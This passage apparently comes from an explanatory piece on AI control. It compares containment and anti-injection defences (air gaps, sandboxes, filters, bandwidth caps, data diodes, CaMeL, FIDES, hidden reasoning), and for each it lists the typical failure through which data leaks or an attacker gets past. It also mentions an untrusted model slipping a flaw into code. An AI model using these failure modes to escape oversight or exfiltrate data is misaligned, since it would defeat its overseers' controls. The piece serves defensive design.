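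A cap can also limit how much one model influences another. A commenter on *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* suggests having a weaker, trusted model do all the work while asking a stronger, untrusted model yes/no questions. The commenter thinks it would be extremely hard for the stronger model to insert a hidden flaw into a program this way. Nobody in the discussion reports having tested this. A single "yes" could still do harm if the question were "Is it safe to delete this check?"

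A designer can judge a combination of defences by listing what each one depends on and looking for dependencies that two or more share. The table compares the dependencies of the six alternatives and the one-way designs from earlier sections.

| Approach and mechanism | What it guarantees | Trusted base | Typical failure | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap: no network connection | Nothing enters or leaves over a network | Staff, removable media, no forgotten wireless hardware | A USB stick brings in malware or takes out data | Manual transfers and updates |
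| Sandbox: a container or virtual machine isolates code | Code affects the outside only through the connections provided | Kernel or hypervisor, and connected services | A connected service offers a way out | Set-up work, missing tools |
| Allowed destinations: a proxy or firewall blocks the rest | No direct traffic to unlisted destinations | Blocking software and every listed service | A listed service stores or forwards data | Missing sites, upkeep of the list |
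| Filter or guard: software inspects content | Exact for simple formats, only a probability for free text | The filter | An attacker finds wording that passes | Blocked legitimate messages |
| Trained resistance: the model learns to ignore attacks | Nothing certain, only fewer successful attacks | The model | An attacker finds wording that works | Almost none |
| Bandwidth cap: a limit on outgoing data | No more than a set amount leaves per day | The limiter, and no uncapped link | Small secrets fit under the cap | Possible delays at busy times |
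| Data diode: no hardware for the return direction | No signal travels back over the link | The hardware, and no other link | A second link, or harmful data in the permitted direction | No requests or acknowledgements |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: cached pages and disabled features | Browsing sends no live requests to outside sites | OpenAI's servers and apps | Data leaves through another feature | Old or missing pages, fewer features |
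| OpenAI's read-only web access: a proxy allows page requests | No changes to websites, if every site follows the convention | The proxy and every reachable website | A site accepts edits through page requests | No forms or other submissions |
| CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads untrusted data | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan | Interpreter, policies and trusted inputs | False values, or a plan that allows too much | Fewer completed tasks, policies to write |
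| FIDES: labels on data, checked before each tool call | Tool calls follow the label policy | Labels, policy and checking software | Wrong labels, or leaks through the choice of steps | Fewer completed tasks |
| Scientist AI: a predictor that only answers questions | Training doesn't reward the effects of its answers | The training process and whoever controls access | Someone connects it to a program that acts | People have to carry out any action |
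| Reasoning kept from graders: rewards depend only on answers and actions | Reasoning can't directly change the reward | Training software and staff | A coding error exposes the reasoning, or training on answers changes it | Some dishonest attempts earn full reward |
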